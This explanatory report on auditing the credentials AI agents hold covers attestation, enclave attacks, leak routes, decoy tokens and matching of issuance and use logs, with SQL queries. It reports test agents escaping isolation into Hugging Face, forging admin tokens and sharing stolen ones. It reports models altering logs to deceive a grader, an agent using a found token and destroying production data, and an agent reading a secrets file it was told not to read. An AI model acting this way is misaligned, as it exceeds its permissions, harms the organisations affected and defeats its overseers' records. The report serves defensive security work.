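A hardware report, like an SVID, doesn't change when the agent reads the supplier's portal password in an email. Hashing the agent's entire memory wouldn't help, because the contents change constantly and nobody could list the approved values. Measurement can also miss tools, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) observes that an agent in an attested enclave can still silently acquire new ones.

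A correct attestation report doesn't predict what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. A measured safety filter can also fail. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the attestation report could be valid every time it missed some. They warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

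*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes attesting behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is designed for agents on shared supercomputers and attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. For the invoice agent, such constraints could forbid any payment without a matching purchase order. They would catch a payment to a stranger even if the agent's software were genuine, but not a fraudulent payment that satisfied every constraint.

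Even if nobody can copy a key out of the chip, whoever steers the agent can still use it, as with any key-bound token. An intruder on the server can also have the chip sign requests for as long as the break-in lasts. Once the firm removes the intruder, they can no longer use the key, whereas a copied key would keep working until its certificate expired. The intruder might have the chip sign some requests in advance, to use after being removed, but a relying party can prevent this by requiring each signature to include a new nonce.

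### Attacks on server enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack, TEE.fail. According to The Hacker News (2025), it used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's or AMD's own checks still rated as trusted. SecurityWeek reports that the attack requires physical access to the machine, and that an attacker can use stolen attestation keys to help compromise Nvidia's protection for GPUs.

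An attacker with a server's attestation key can sign a false report that describes any software as the approved harness. If the verifier accepts every genuine machine from a manufacturer, the attacker can use a key from any one of them. If the verifier keeps a list of permitted machines, the key must come from a server on that list.

Intel and AMD both published advisories on memory bus interposition attacks. In its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan to provide mitigations because SEV-SNP was never meant to cover physical attacks. Omega, which depends on SEV-SNP, also excludes physical attacks.

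Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked the signatures on updates to their internal code. Manufacturers can often fix flaws like these with an update, and the verifier should then refuse reports from machines that haven't installed it.

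### When hardware evidence is worth its cost

A firm that runs its own agents and is mainly worried about theft should start by holding its keys in hardware. This stops the most common kind of copying and doesn't require a list of approved software. If the firm then wants software reports, the broker that holds the payment key is a better place to start than the agents. The broker is a small program that rarely changes, so its list of approved values stays short, and the agents' prompts can change daily without affecting it. At the prices Jin and colleagues paid, two attested brokers would cost about $280 a month, a tenth of the cost of attesting all twenty agents.

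Hardware reports of which software is running are most useful when the operator is the party under suspicion. The vendor in the earlier example claims its support agent can't move money, although its engineers gave the agent a payment key. Almost everything a customer can inspect comes from software the vendor controls, but the vendor can't simply edit a hardware report. A design like Proof-of-Guardrail would let the vendor prove which public program supervises its agent while keeping the prompt private.

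The vendor must not have physical access to the hardware, because after TEE.fail a report from a server in the vendor's own building is weak evidence. The customer should require a data centre run by another company and accept only machines which that company has identified. An outside auditor should run the verifier and approve the reference values, because RFC 9334 allows one organisation to fill several roles and a vendor that verifies itself can approve anything. As Sokolov acknowledges, trust is still necessary, but it moves to the hardware manufacturer and the verifier.

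The bank also has to refuse payments from unattested software. It could cancel the vendor's old payment key and issue a payment credential only for a key inside the attested environment. If the old key still works outside that environment, the vendor can let the customer inspect an attested support agent while a second, unattested agent pays refunds, and every hardware report will still be correct.

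## Credentials an agent obtains outside the issuing system

The invoice agent received the supplier's portal password by email, outside the firm's identity system. To find such credentials, an auditor has to know how agents obtain them, because each route leaves traces in a different place.

### Seven routes

The invoice agent could gain access without the firm's issuers in at least seven ways:

- **A person pastes in a personal token.** Maria wants the agent to file a document in a system it can't open, so she creates an access token in her own name and puts it in the chat.
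- **The agent reads a secret from a file,** such as the old configuration file with a copy of the payment key.
- **The agent works in a user's logged-in browser.** The browser already has a session cookie, which a service accepts in place of a new login, for each service that the user has open.
- **Another agent shares a token,** perhaps by including it in a message about an order.
- **The agent registers an account.** It signs up for a file-conversion service and now has a password there.
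- **A stolen signing key produces valid-looking tokens.** Whoever has the key can create them without the issuer.
- **A person acts for the agent.** The agent's output asks Maria to make a payment from her own login, and she does. No credential changes hands.

The table shows whether each technique would reveal or block access by these routes. "Partly" means that the technique provides some evidence or protection but leaves a gap.

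| Route | SVID | Issuance log | Hardware attestation | Use log | Secret scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted personal token | No: the agent's name stays the same | Partly: lists the token under the person's name | No: the report doesn't cover chat text | Partly: shows the person's name, perhaps with an unfamiliar address | Partly: finds it in the transcript if the format is familiar |
| Secret in a file | No: the process hasn't changed | Partly: may list the secret, but for another program | No: the report covers programs, not every file they read | Partly: shows the key in use, but not which program used it | Yes, if the scan covers the file and recognises the secret |
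| Logged-in browser | No: the browser presents the user's cookie | Partly: shows the user's login but not the agent | No: the browser is genuine | Partly: shows the user acting, perhaps unusually fast | Rarely: the cookie stays in the browser's storage |
| Token from another agent | No: each agent keeps its own name | Partly: names only the first agent | Partly: a chip keeps a private key from being copied, but not a bearer token | Partly: may show one token at two addresses | Partly: finds it if the scan covers the agents' messages |
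| Self-registered account | No: the outside service doesn't ask for an SVID | No: the outside service is the issuer | No: the software hasn't changed | Partly: the service sees a new customer but not whose agent it is | Partly: finds the password if the agent saves it |
| Stolen signing key | No: a forged SVID passes the same checks | Yes, if somebody notices that the token has no entry | Partly: a chip prevents copying of the key, but not its misuse | Partly: records a token that looks valid by itself | Partly: may find the key, but not the tokens |
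| Person acts for the agent | No: the agent presents nothing | No: nobody issues anything | No: the software hasn't changed | No: correctly shows that the person acted | No: there is no secret to find |

Logs of credential use provide at least partial evidence for six of the seven routes. Secret scanning is the only technique in the table that can find a stray credential before anyone uses it.

### What the agents held in the Hugging Face incident

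In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running those models escaped their isolated environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the credentials the agents obtained.

| What the agents could use | When | What showed it |
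|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to OpenAI's internal package service | From 26 June | A check of the service after it failed on 4 July |
| An exposed account at another company's storage service | By 9 July | Files that the agents had stored there |
| 14 exposed tokens of Hugging Face users | 10 July | The agents' shared message board |
| Hugging Face's credentials for its cloud accounts, private network, code and staff messaging | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security monitoring |
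| Administrator tokens forged with a stolen signing key | 13 and 19 July | The investigation after an alert on 19 July |
| 22 administrator accounts that the models had created | Removed on 20 July | The same investigation |

One agent posted the 14 user tokens the agents had found to the message board after confirming that the accounts could write to Hugging Face, which made the tokens available to agents in later tests. OpenAI had given many test environments the same credential for the package service, so the name on that credential did not identify the agent using it.

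The forged tokens were the hardest to revoke. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator token. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to keep a foothold in the system because they could create a new credential at any time. Revoking these tokens individually achieves little until the operator replaces the signing key.

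Gulf News' *Experimental AI agent used exposed credentials to access additional online accounts* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI's later report says the customer's application did not require authentication, so even a complete list of credentials could have missed this access.

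Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its monitoring system had flagged the intrusion by correlating several security signals. Staff then used an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions and map the credentials the agents had touched. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, lists about 17,600 actions and says the company reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

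Much of the evidence about these credentials therefore came from the agents' own working records, which investigators can't count on having next time. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the test's automatic grader. However, none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

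The two companies linked their investigations by comparing credentials. On 20 July, ten days after the agents obtained the 14 user tokens, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the storage account and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In June, for example, an alert had led its staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

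An issuance log at OpenAI would not have listed the exposed tokens, because OpenAI never issued them. A log at Hugging Face would have shown 14 ordinary entries, each under a different real user's name. Checking tokens against the log would have identified only the forged ones, because they would have had no entries.

### A leaked secret and a valid sign-in

In a case that Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026, an attacker's agent started with a single client secret, a password that an application uses to identify itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, the agent found the secret in public code on GitHub and signed in to Microsoft's identity service as the application. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from a vault where the victim kept other secrets.

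The article gives the perspective of GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco* (2026) stresses that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Some reports connect the case to ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test security, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

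One leaked secret gave the agent access to a vault of others, so counting only the secrets it held directly would have badly understated its reach. The victim's issuance records would have been accurate but unhelpful, since the secret was genuine and belonged to a real application. The sign-in was also valid, so an alarm for failed logins would not have gone off. The requests to the vault were better evidence, because a batch of them failed about 28 seconds before the agent succeeded with the same secret.

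Examining many sign-in records together can also reveal stolen application credentials. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four credentials stolen from a software company. In one customer's system, the intruders also added new secrets valid until 2028. Replacing the stolen credentials would not have removed these secrets, so after any leak the operator also has to search for credentials created while the leaked one still worked.

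Leaked secrets are common, and many stay valid for years. GitGuardian counted 28.6 million new leaked secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also retested secrets that were valid in 2022 and found more than 64% still valid in January 2026. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks, but both figures are consistent with the other cases here.

### Credentials that arrive by accident

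TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two cases from NordLayer, a network security vendor. They are closer to ordinary office work, such as reading invoices, than the two cases above.

In one case, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. When a new copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant read all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

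The assistant needed one token but obtained every credential in the file. NordLayer's session monitoring revealed this, and the assistant also said in its output that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. A use log at the human resources system would have had no entry unless somebody used that system's token.

In the other case, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the official connection appeared to block it. The employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would. Confluence would probably have recorded only an employee creating a token and reading pages. Only the conversation record showed that an AI agent was reading the pages and that the employee was getting around a restriction.

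Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security vendor, found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, with 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories. The secrets included a production database password and the owner password for a database of medical records.

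Secrets appeared in about 1.9% of the 103,617 repositories that contained such a file. This figure doesn't cover private projects, where developers may be more careless because they expect nobody else to look. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the tool automatically sets the version-control software to ignore the file, and that developers had created and committed these copies by hand. That can't be the whole explanation, because Apiiro found that Claude had co-authored the relevant change in 539 repositories.

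TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a similar finding. A security firm scanned about 46,500 software packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files contained live credentials. Radware's *The New .env*, another vendor study, looked at the instruction files that developers write for agents. Of the keys that Radware could test conclusively, 60% still worked.

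Agents can also act through a user's account without anyone copying a secret. Glow, an endpoint security vendor, found more than 13,000 screenshots of companies' internal software that coding agents had posted publicly for reviewers to see. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, 93% of the cases involved repositories under a developer's own username. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies in new 'PixelLeak'* describes a manufacturer whose security team missed the leak because the images were outside the company's GitHub account.

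### Whether agents look for credentials

An operator could reasonably object that most agents never seek credentials. The Hugging Face agents ran without the usual safeguards, on a test that rewarded them for breaking into software, and they sought credentials as a way to get the test's answers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a simulated repository with nine planted secrets. The agent found eight in every run where it investigated, but the model declined to use them, suggesting some restraint.

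The reply is probably right about what most agents set out to do, but an agent can end up with credentials without seeking them. NordLayer's coding assistant initially read a file that its instructions told it to read. Secrets accumulated in Apiiro's settings files because developers clicked a button. The invoice agent got the portal password by doing its job. An attacker who later steers any of these agents can use every credential the agent can access, including secrets it had ignored for months.

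Some agents start searching when they get stuck. OpenAI's models never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. In May, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face token just to look for a file that its task was missing.

The same thing can happen in everyday programming. NHIMG, a site about machine identities, describes a coding agent that ran into a credential error, searched its workspace and found a long-lived token in an unrelated file. It used the token, which led to the loss of production data and backups. A sensible harness would stop the task and alert a person after a refused login or a missing credential, instead of letting the model keep trying. This would waste some time on harmless errors, but it would interrupt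 the agent at the point where several of these cases went wrong.

### Removing secrets and limiting destinations

The operator should start by removing any secrets that the agent doesn't need from its files, settings and environment variables. A broker can attach the credentials that the agent needs for its work. In NordLayer's first case, putting the one necessary token in its own file would have kept the human resources token out of the first nine or ten sessions, but the later search through the environment variables would still have exposed it.

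Removing secrets from one place may not be enough. Microsoft (2026) found that when secrets were removed from the environment of one of a coding agent's tools, another tool could still read them. Anthropic has since fixed this flaw. The operator should test the cleanup by running a harmless search for remaining secrets with every tool the agent has. New secrets will still appear afterward as emails arrive and people paste things into chats.

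A written instruction not to read a secret is much weaker protection than removing the secret. The blog eve.gd (2026) describes a colleague who instructed Claude Code not to read a particular file of secrets, but it read the file anyway. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, explains that this can happen in ordinary work when an agent connecting a program to a service opens the file to find the key's name and so reads the key as well.

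An outbound gateway limits where the agent can use credentials it finds. If the invoice agent may connect only to the mail service, the accounting system, the bank and the model provider, it can't log in to the supplier's portal or register an account at a file-conversion service. The gateway also records refused connections, and a request for an unfamiliar portal suggests that the agent has found a credential.

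The gateway's main weakness is the list of permitted destinations. If the list includes GitHub, the agent can reach both the company's account and a developer's personal one at the same address, and a gateway that can't read the encrypted traffic can't distinguish them. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access either, but they could reach a shared internal service that did. The operator therefore has to apply the limits to every service behind the gateway that can make its own connections. These controls don't stop a person from acting on the agent's output elsewhere.

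### Scanning for secrets

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many keys start with a prefix that identifies the provider, and others stand out as long random strings. Some scanners then check whether the credential still works. According to Infobae, GitHub's scanner covers a repository's whole history, all its branches, comments and discussions, and is free for public repositories.

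Passwords are harder to recognise. Apiiro reports that two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly miss a password in a saved command because it looks like any other word. They would miss the supplier's portal password for the same reason. Agents have also created new places to search, so the operator should add settings folders, memory files, chat transcripts and handover notes to the scan.

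The operator can improve the results by searching for known secrets instead of secret-like patterns. A scanner can hash the strings in the agent's files and compare them with hashes of the secrets in the firm's vault, made with the same hashing key. If the vault contains the payment key, this would find the copy in the old configuration file, whatever the payment key looked like. It would still miss the supplier's password, which was never in the vault. The operator needs to protect the hashing key carefully, or a thief could use it to test guesses at the weaker passwords.

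When a scan finds a live credential, the operator has to revoke it, since deleting the text leaves copies in the repository's history and on other people's machines. In GitGuardian's test, the agent recovered a key that the next change had removed. The firm should work out beforehand which programs depend on each credential. Otherwise, staff will hesitate to revoke a payment key, for example, because they don't know what will stop working, and they may have little time to decide, as Microsoft's case shows.

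### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but gives access to nothing, and its issuer raises an alarm whenever someone presents it. No legitimate program has a reason to use it, so the alarm should rarely be false. For the invoice agent, the firm could set one up as follows:

1. Create a key for an empty test account at a service the firm controls, in the same format as its real keys.
2. Put the key in a folder that the agent can read but doesn't need for its work.
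3. Use a different decoy in each place, so that an alarm identifies the file it came from.
4. Record the decoys in a sealed list, as with the entries planted to test a monitor.
5. Have the service refuse the key, save the details of the request and alert the security team.

Suppose a folder contains four real keys and two decoys, and an agent tries three of the six at random. The chance that all three are real is 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4, or 20%, so the chance of an alarm is 80%. If the agent tries only one key, the chance of an alarm falls to 33%. Decoys therefore work best against an agent that tests everything it finds, as one of the Hugging Face agents apparently did with the 14 user tokens.

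People who have investigated such attacks support using decoys. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, and TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that defenders should deploy deception technologies against ARTEX. There is some evidence that attackers' agents fall for decoys. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy sensors received requests from agents running ARTEX between 3 October and 5 November. Those sensors imitated AI services, so this supports decoy credentials only indirectly.

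An agent that reads a decoy without using it raises no alarm at the issuer. NordLayer's assistant could have read one in all ten sessions unnoticed. To catch this, the firm can have its gateway search the text sent to the model provider for the exact decoy strings. If the gateway can read that traffic, the firm would learn about the problem in the first session. Decoys can't reveal access gained through a browser session, an account the agent registered itself or a favour from a colleague.

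### Refusing bearer tokens

If Hugging Face had accepted only key-bound tokens, the agents that found the 14 exposed user tokens could not have used them. Refusing bearer tokens is the strongest defence against pasted and shared tokens, and the firm can do this at its own mail and accounting services.

The bank and other outside services may offer only static keys. Requiring tokens to be bound to a key also does not stop an agent from using a browser session, because the agent works inside the browser that already has access. The requirement does not prevent forgery either, since somebody with the issuer's signing key can create a token bound to their own key. Receipts from the issuance log protect better against forgery.

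Microsoft recommends managed identities for applications on cloud platforms. The platform authenticates the program, so developers have no secret to store. Services that don't support managed identities still need secrets, and the firm should limit how long those last. It should also switch off personal access tokens where staff don't need them. In NordLayer's Confluence case, that would have prevented the employee from creating a token.

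### Rules for staff

Some routes depend entirely on what people do, and a rule that just says "never share credentials with an agent" will fail the first time somebody has a deadline. The firm needs a short list that covers the situations staff will actually meet:

- Don't paste a password, token or key into an agent's chat or into any document it reads.
- If the agent lacks access, ask a named team for it. The team must answer within an hour or so, or people will go back to making their own tokens.
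- Let an agent use a browser only through a separate profile that is logged in to the agent's own accounts.
- Report any slip at once, so that somebody can revoke the credential. Nobody gets into trouble for reporting.
- Don't carry out an action for an agent if the access policy forbids the agent to do it.

NordLayer also favours approved ways of getting access over restrictions alone, because employees can get around restrictions. The reporting rule also matters because the person who pasted in a token is often the only one who knows that the agent has it.

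The last rule is the hardest to enforce. If the agent's output tells Maria that an invoice is urgent and she pays it from her own login, the bank's log will be complete and accurate but won't show the agent's involvement. The firm could require her to attach the agent's task number to any payment it suggests, then compare those payments with the agent's transcripts, but this depends on her remembering to attach the number. For large payments, the firm should have a second person check the supplier's details by calling a number already on file, whoever or whatever suggested the payment.

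## Matching credentials issued against credentials used

A service that accepts a stray credential from an agent usually logs the use. A firm can find these uses by comparing the services' logs with its own issuance log, because a use with no matching issuance suggests that the agent got the credential elsewhere. How well this works depends on who writes each log and how many services take part.

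### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Suppose the invoice agent's harness records each credential it presents in a hash-chained log, and witnesses cosign the log every minute. On 12 March the agent logs in to the supplier's portal with the password from the email. The harness has no code for recording web logins, so it writes nothing. Every hash and cosignature is still valid, so the log has integrity, but it is incomplete because the login is missing.

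Nguyen and Husain found a related gap in their own signed, hash-chained log. The log exposed every edit they tried, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A signed tree head saved by someone else makes such deletions detectable because it includes the number of entries, but it can't reveal events that were never logged.

Financial auditors have long tested the two properties separately. As Zhao points out, they check completeness by tracing outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the company's books. An agent's log has no outside record to check it against unless somebody creates one.

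A log can also contain an event but omit the details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures action coverage (whether relevant actions appear in the record) separately from record fidelity (whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct what happened). For matching credentials, the most damaging omission is the token identifier. If a mail service records only that the invoice agent read a mailbox at 10:02, the auditor can't tell which token the agent used.

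### Why signatures can't prove completeness

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can't support a claim of full compliance, using a model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. The model also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

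Take the claim that the invoice agent presented only permitted credentials in March, and consider two possible histories:

- The agent followed the policy all month.
- The agent did everything in the first history and also logged in to the supplier's portal. The harness didn't record the login, and neither did any independent writer whose records the auditor has.

The auditor's records are identical in both histories, so a rule must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

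The same reasoning shows that no sound rule can ever support the claim that no violation occurred if, whatever happened, one more violation could have occurred without changing any independent record. A sound rule never supports a false claim. Even when the claim is true, a hidden violation would make it false and leave the records the same, so the rule can't support it then either. Signing the agent's log, chaining its entries or depositing checkpoints with an outsider makes no difference, because omitting an action changes none of the entries these measures protect.

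A claim is much easier to refute than to support. If the accounting system logged the agent presenting a token that has no entry in a complete issuance log, then the agent used an unlogged token in every history that fits the records. That one use refutes a claim that every token was logged, even if half the other logs are missing. Supporting a claim requires records that would reveal any violation, a condition Zhao presents as necessary but possibly not sufficient. For example, the auditor may also need evidence that no action can bypass the gateway.

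It is generous to assume that the audited party never invents entries, because a vendor that discovered an embarrassing use of a credential could add a backdated issuance entry to match it. An auditor with an earlier tree head would catch this, because the new entry would come after that head despite its earlier date. Dropping the assumption doesn't make the agent's log more conclusive, since it only adds possible histories for the auditor to rule out. It also weakens refutations that rely on the agent's own entries.

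### What happened when a harness wrote false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log written by their own runtime, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard.

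The researchers then gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a claim the model never wrote, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

Records also lost content without any interference. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves no record of either the reply or the rejection. For this and a similar reason, the records of 19 of its 28 runs in one set looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made.

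As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second record, which they call a ledger. A separate process logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. The harness couldn't write to the ledger, and in the strictest test it could reach the network only through the logging proxy. The researchers then compared the two records, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite.

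The strictest test used 84 runs of three harnesses, with a model from a company whose models were not used in the earlier runs. The researchers fixed every comparison rule before the first run. They then made altered copies of 66 records, each with one change.

| Change to the record | Altered copies | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entry | 19 | 19 |
| Rewritten entry | 17 | 16 |
| Omitted entry | 30 | 29 |
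| Total | 66 | 64 |

The check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. To test whether the rules were too lax, the researchers also compared unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and every comparison raised an alarm.

Reading the record carefully was a poor substitute. On another set of 115 altered copies, one model detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A second model detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%.

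On an earlier set of records, the comparison found 109 of 115 changes but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, even with the exemptions that the researchers had chosen in advance. False alarms fell to one only after they added exemptions for other text that harnesses legitimately write.

These experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes and records of agent runs, so applying their results to credential logs is an inference. The central weakness is the same, since a log with one writer has nothing to check it against. Matching should be easier with credentials, because two identifiers either agree or don't, whereas Dai and colleagues needed special rules to split each harness's text into comparable pieces. Coverage is likely to be harder, because their sandbox had one exit, while a firm's agents may use dozens of services.

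They also attacked the comparison itself, using a model that knew the rules to try to add false entries that would pass. The model never succeeded with new text, but all 35 of its attempts that reused a genuine sentence passed the original check. A stolen token poses the same problem because its identifier matches a real issuance. The firm therefore has to compare who used each token, where and when, as well as its identifier.

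### How to compare the logs

The auditor and the operator first agree on the claim and the decision rule, in the form of the worksheet for policy A-1. The comparison then has six steps:

1. **Collect the logs from their writers.** The issuers supply the issuance logs and the services supply the use logs, each with a signed count of its entries so that nobody can shorten a file unnoticed. The issuance logs should start earlier than the use logs by the longest token lifetime.
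2. **Select the agent's uses** by its name and by the network addresses of its machines. A search by name alone leaves out every credential in somebody else's name.
3. **Join the logs** on the issuer and the token identifier.
4. **Compare in both directions,** listing uses with no issuance and issuances with no use.
5. **Check the matches** for a token that the wrong agent used, or that somebody used at the wrong service or outside its validity period.
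6. **Explain what is left over,** and apply the decision rule.

In SQL, a common database language, steps 3 to 5 could look like this:

```sql
-- Used, but no recorded issuance
SELECT u.* FROM uses u
LEFT JOIN issuances i
  ON u.issuer = i.issuer AND u.token_id = i.token_id
WHERE i.token_id IS NULL;

-- Issued, but no recorded use
SELECT i.* FROM issuances i
LEFT JOIN uses u
  ON u.issuer = i.issuer AND u.token_id = i.token_id
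WHERE u.token_id IS NULL;

-- Matched, but wrong agent, service or time
SELECT u.* FROM uses u
JOIN issuances i
  ON u.issuer = i.issuer AND u.token_id = i.token_id
WHERE u.agent IS DISTINCT FROM i.agent
   OR u.service IS DISTINCT FROM i.audience
   OR u.used_at NOT BETWEEN i.valid_from AND i.valid_until;
```

The bank's payment key and the model key have no entries in the firm's issuance log. The firm should add each one by hand, with the identifier that appears in the provider's log. Otherwise every payment will appear in the first list, and staff will stop reading it.

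Microsoft's cloud already supports this kind of join. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, puts a unique identifier in every access token it issues and records the identifier in its sign-in logs. The same identifier appears in the activity logs of Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Graph (the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data). Microsoft's documentation includes a query that finds Graph requests with no matching sign-in. A separate session identifier links all the tokens that came from one login, which helps an investigator who has found one stolen token look for others.

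Some entries will go unmatched for ordinary reasons. Microsoft's sample query searches the last four days of both logs, so a request early in that period may seem unmatched because its token was issued before the period began. The identifier is also missing from some Exchange entries that combine several events or come from background processes. A reader of Microsoft's announcement complained that many Teams events had lacked it too. Microsoft replied that its services now record it, but older logs will probably have gaps.

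### A month with twelve unmatched uses

Suppose the firm runs this comparison for April. The services' logs contain 61,200 uses of credentials by the invoice agents, and 12 of them match no issuance. The auditor has to trace each of the 12, because they could include a forged token. Reporting only that 99.98% of uses matched would be accurate but unhelpful.

| Unmatched uses | Service | What the auditor finds | Result |
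|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Document system | A personal token that Maria created | Violation |
| 2 | Accounting system | Tokens from a period when a disk failure destroyed part of the issuance log | Receipts prove that the issuer logged them |
| 1 | Mail service | An identifier with no issuance entry, and no copy or hash of the token | Undecidable |

The nine uses in the document system all have the same token identifier. That system lets employees create their own tokens, so the firm's issuer has no entry for this one. The system's log shows that Maria created it on 9 April. The agent's transcript contains the token from that afternoon, and all nine requests came from the agent's server. The token isn't on policy A-1's list, so these uses contradict the claim for April. The auditor should report them as one stray credential with nine uses, since the firm has only one token to revoke.

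The two tokens at the accounting system have issue times within the ten minutes missing from the log. The accounting system keeps the log entry and receipt for every token it accepts. Both tokens' inclusion proofs match a tree head that witnesses signed before the disk failed, so the issuer did log them. Without those receipts, the right verdict on both tokens would be "undecidable", because a forger who knew about the gap could have dated them to fit it.

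The last use was at the mail service at 03:07 on 23 April. The mail service doesn't yet require receipts, and it recorded the token's identifier but not its hash. The issuer may have released a token without logging it, somebody may have forged one with a stolen signing key, or the mail service may have recorded the identifier wrongly. The auditor can't tell which, and should recommend recording token hashes in future. The firm should replace the signing key without waiting to find out. Even if Maria had never created her token, this one use would have prevented the auditor from supporting the claim.

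The list of tokens issued with no recorded use is much longer. Twenty copies of the agent, each holding two tokens that last five minutes, receive 345,600 tokens in April (20 × 2 × 288 × 30). Even if every recorded use involved a different token, 284,400 of them, or 82%, would have no recorded use. Most of these are harmless, because the harness renews its tokens whether or not it has work to do.

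Nobody can investigate that many tokens individually, so the auditor should group them by agent, service and scope. If no agent used a scope all month, the firm can probably remove it. If a busy service shows thousands of issuances and no uses, its log has probably stopped arriving. The auditor can also compare the service's log with the harness's own record. If a request appears in the harness's record but not in the service's log, one of the two is wrong, and the auditor needs to know which before relying on either. If the harness requested tokens only when it needed them, far fewer would go unused, and an unused token would then deserve a closer look.

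### How many services have to take part

Suppose the agents can reach 40 services and 30 of them supply use logs. If an agent uses a stray credential at one service chosen at random, the comparison misses it 25% of the time (10/40). If the agent uses it at two different services chosen at random, both must be among the ten that supply no logs, so the chance of missing it falls to 5.8% (10/40 × 9/39).

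These figures assume that the choice of service is unrelated to whether it reports. An operator who wants to hide a credential knows which logs the auditor receives and can use it elsewhere. An agent might learn the same thing from the firm's documentation. If half of all stray uses come from somebody who knows and avoids the reporting services, the comparison misses all of that half and 25% of the other, or 62.5% in total.

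| Services that report | Missed at one random service | Missed at two random services | Missed if the user avoids reporting services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 25% | 5.8% | 100% |
| 36 of 40 | 10% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 39 of 40 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% | Nowhere left to hide among the 40 |

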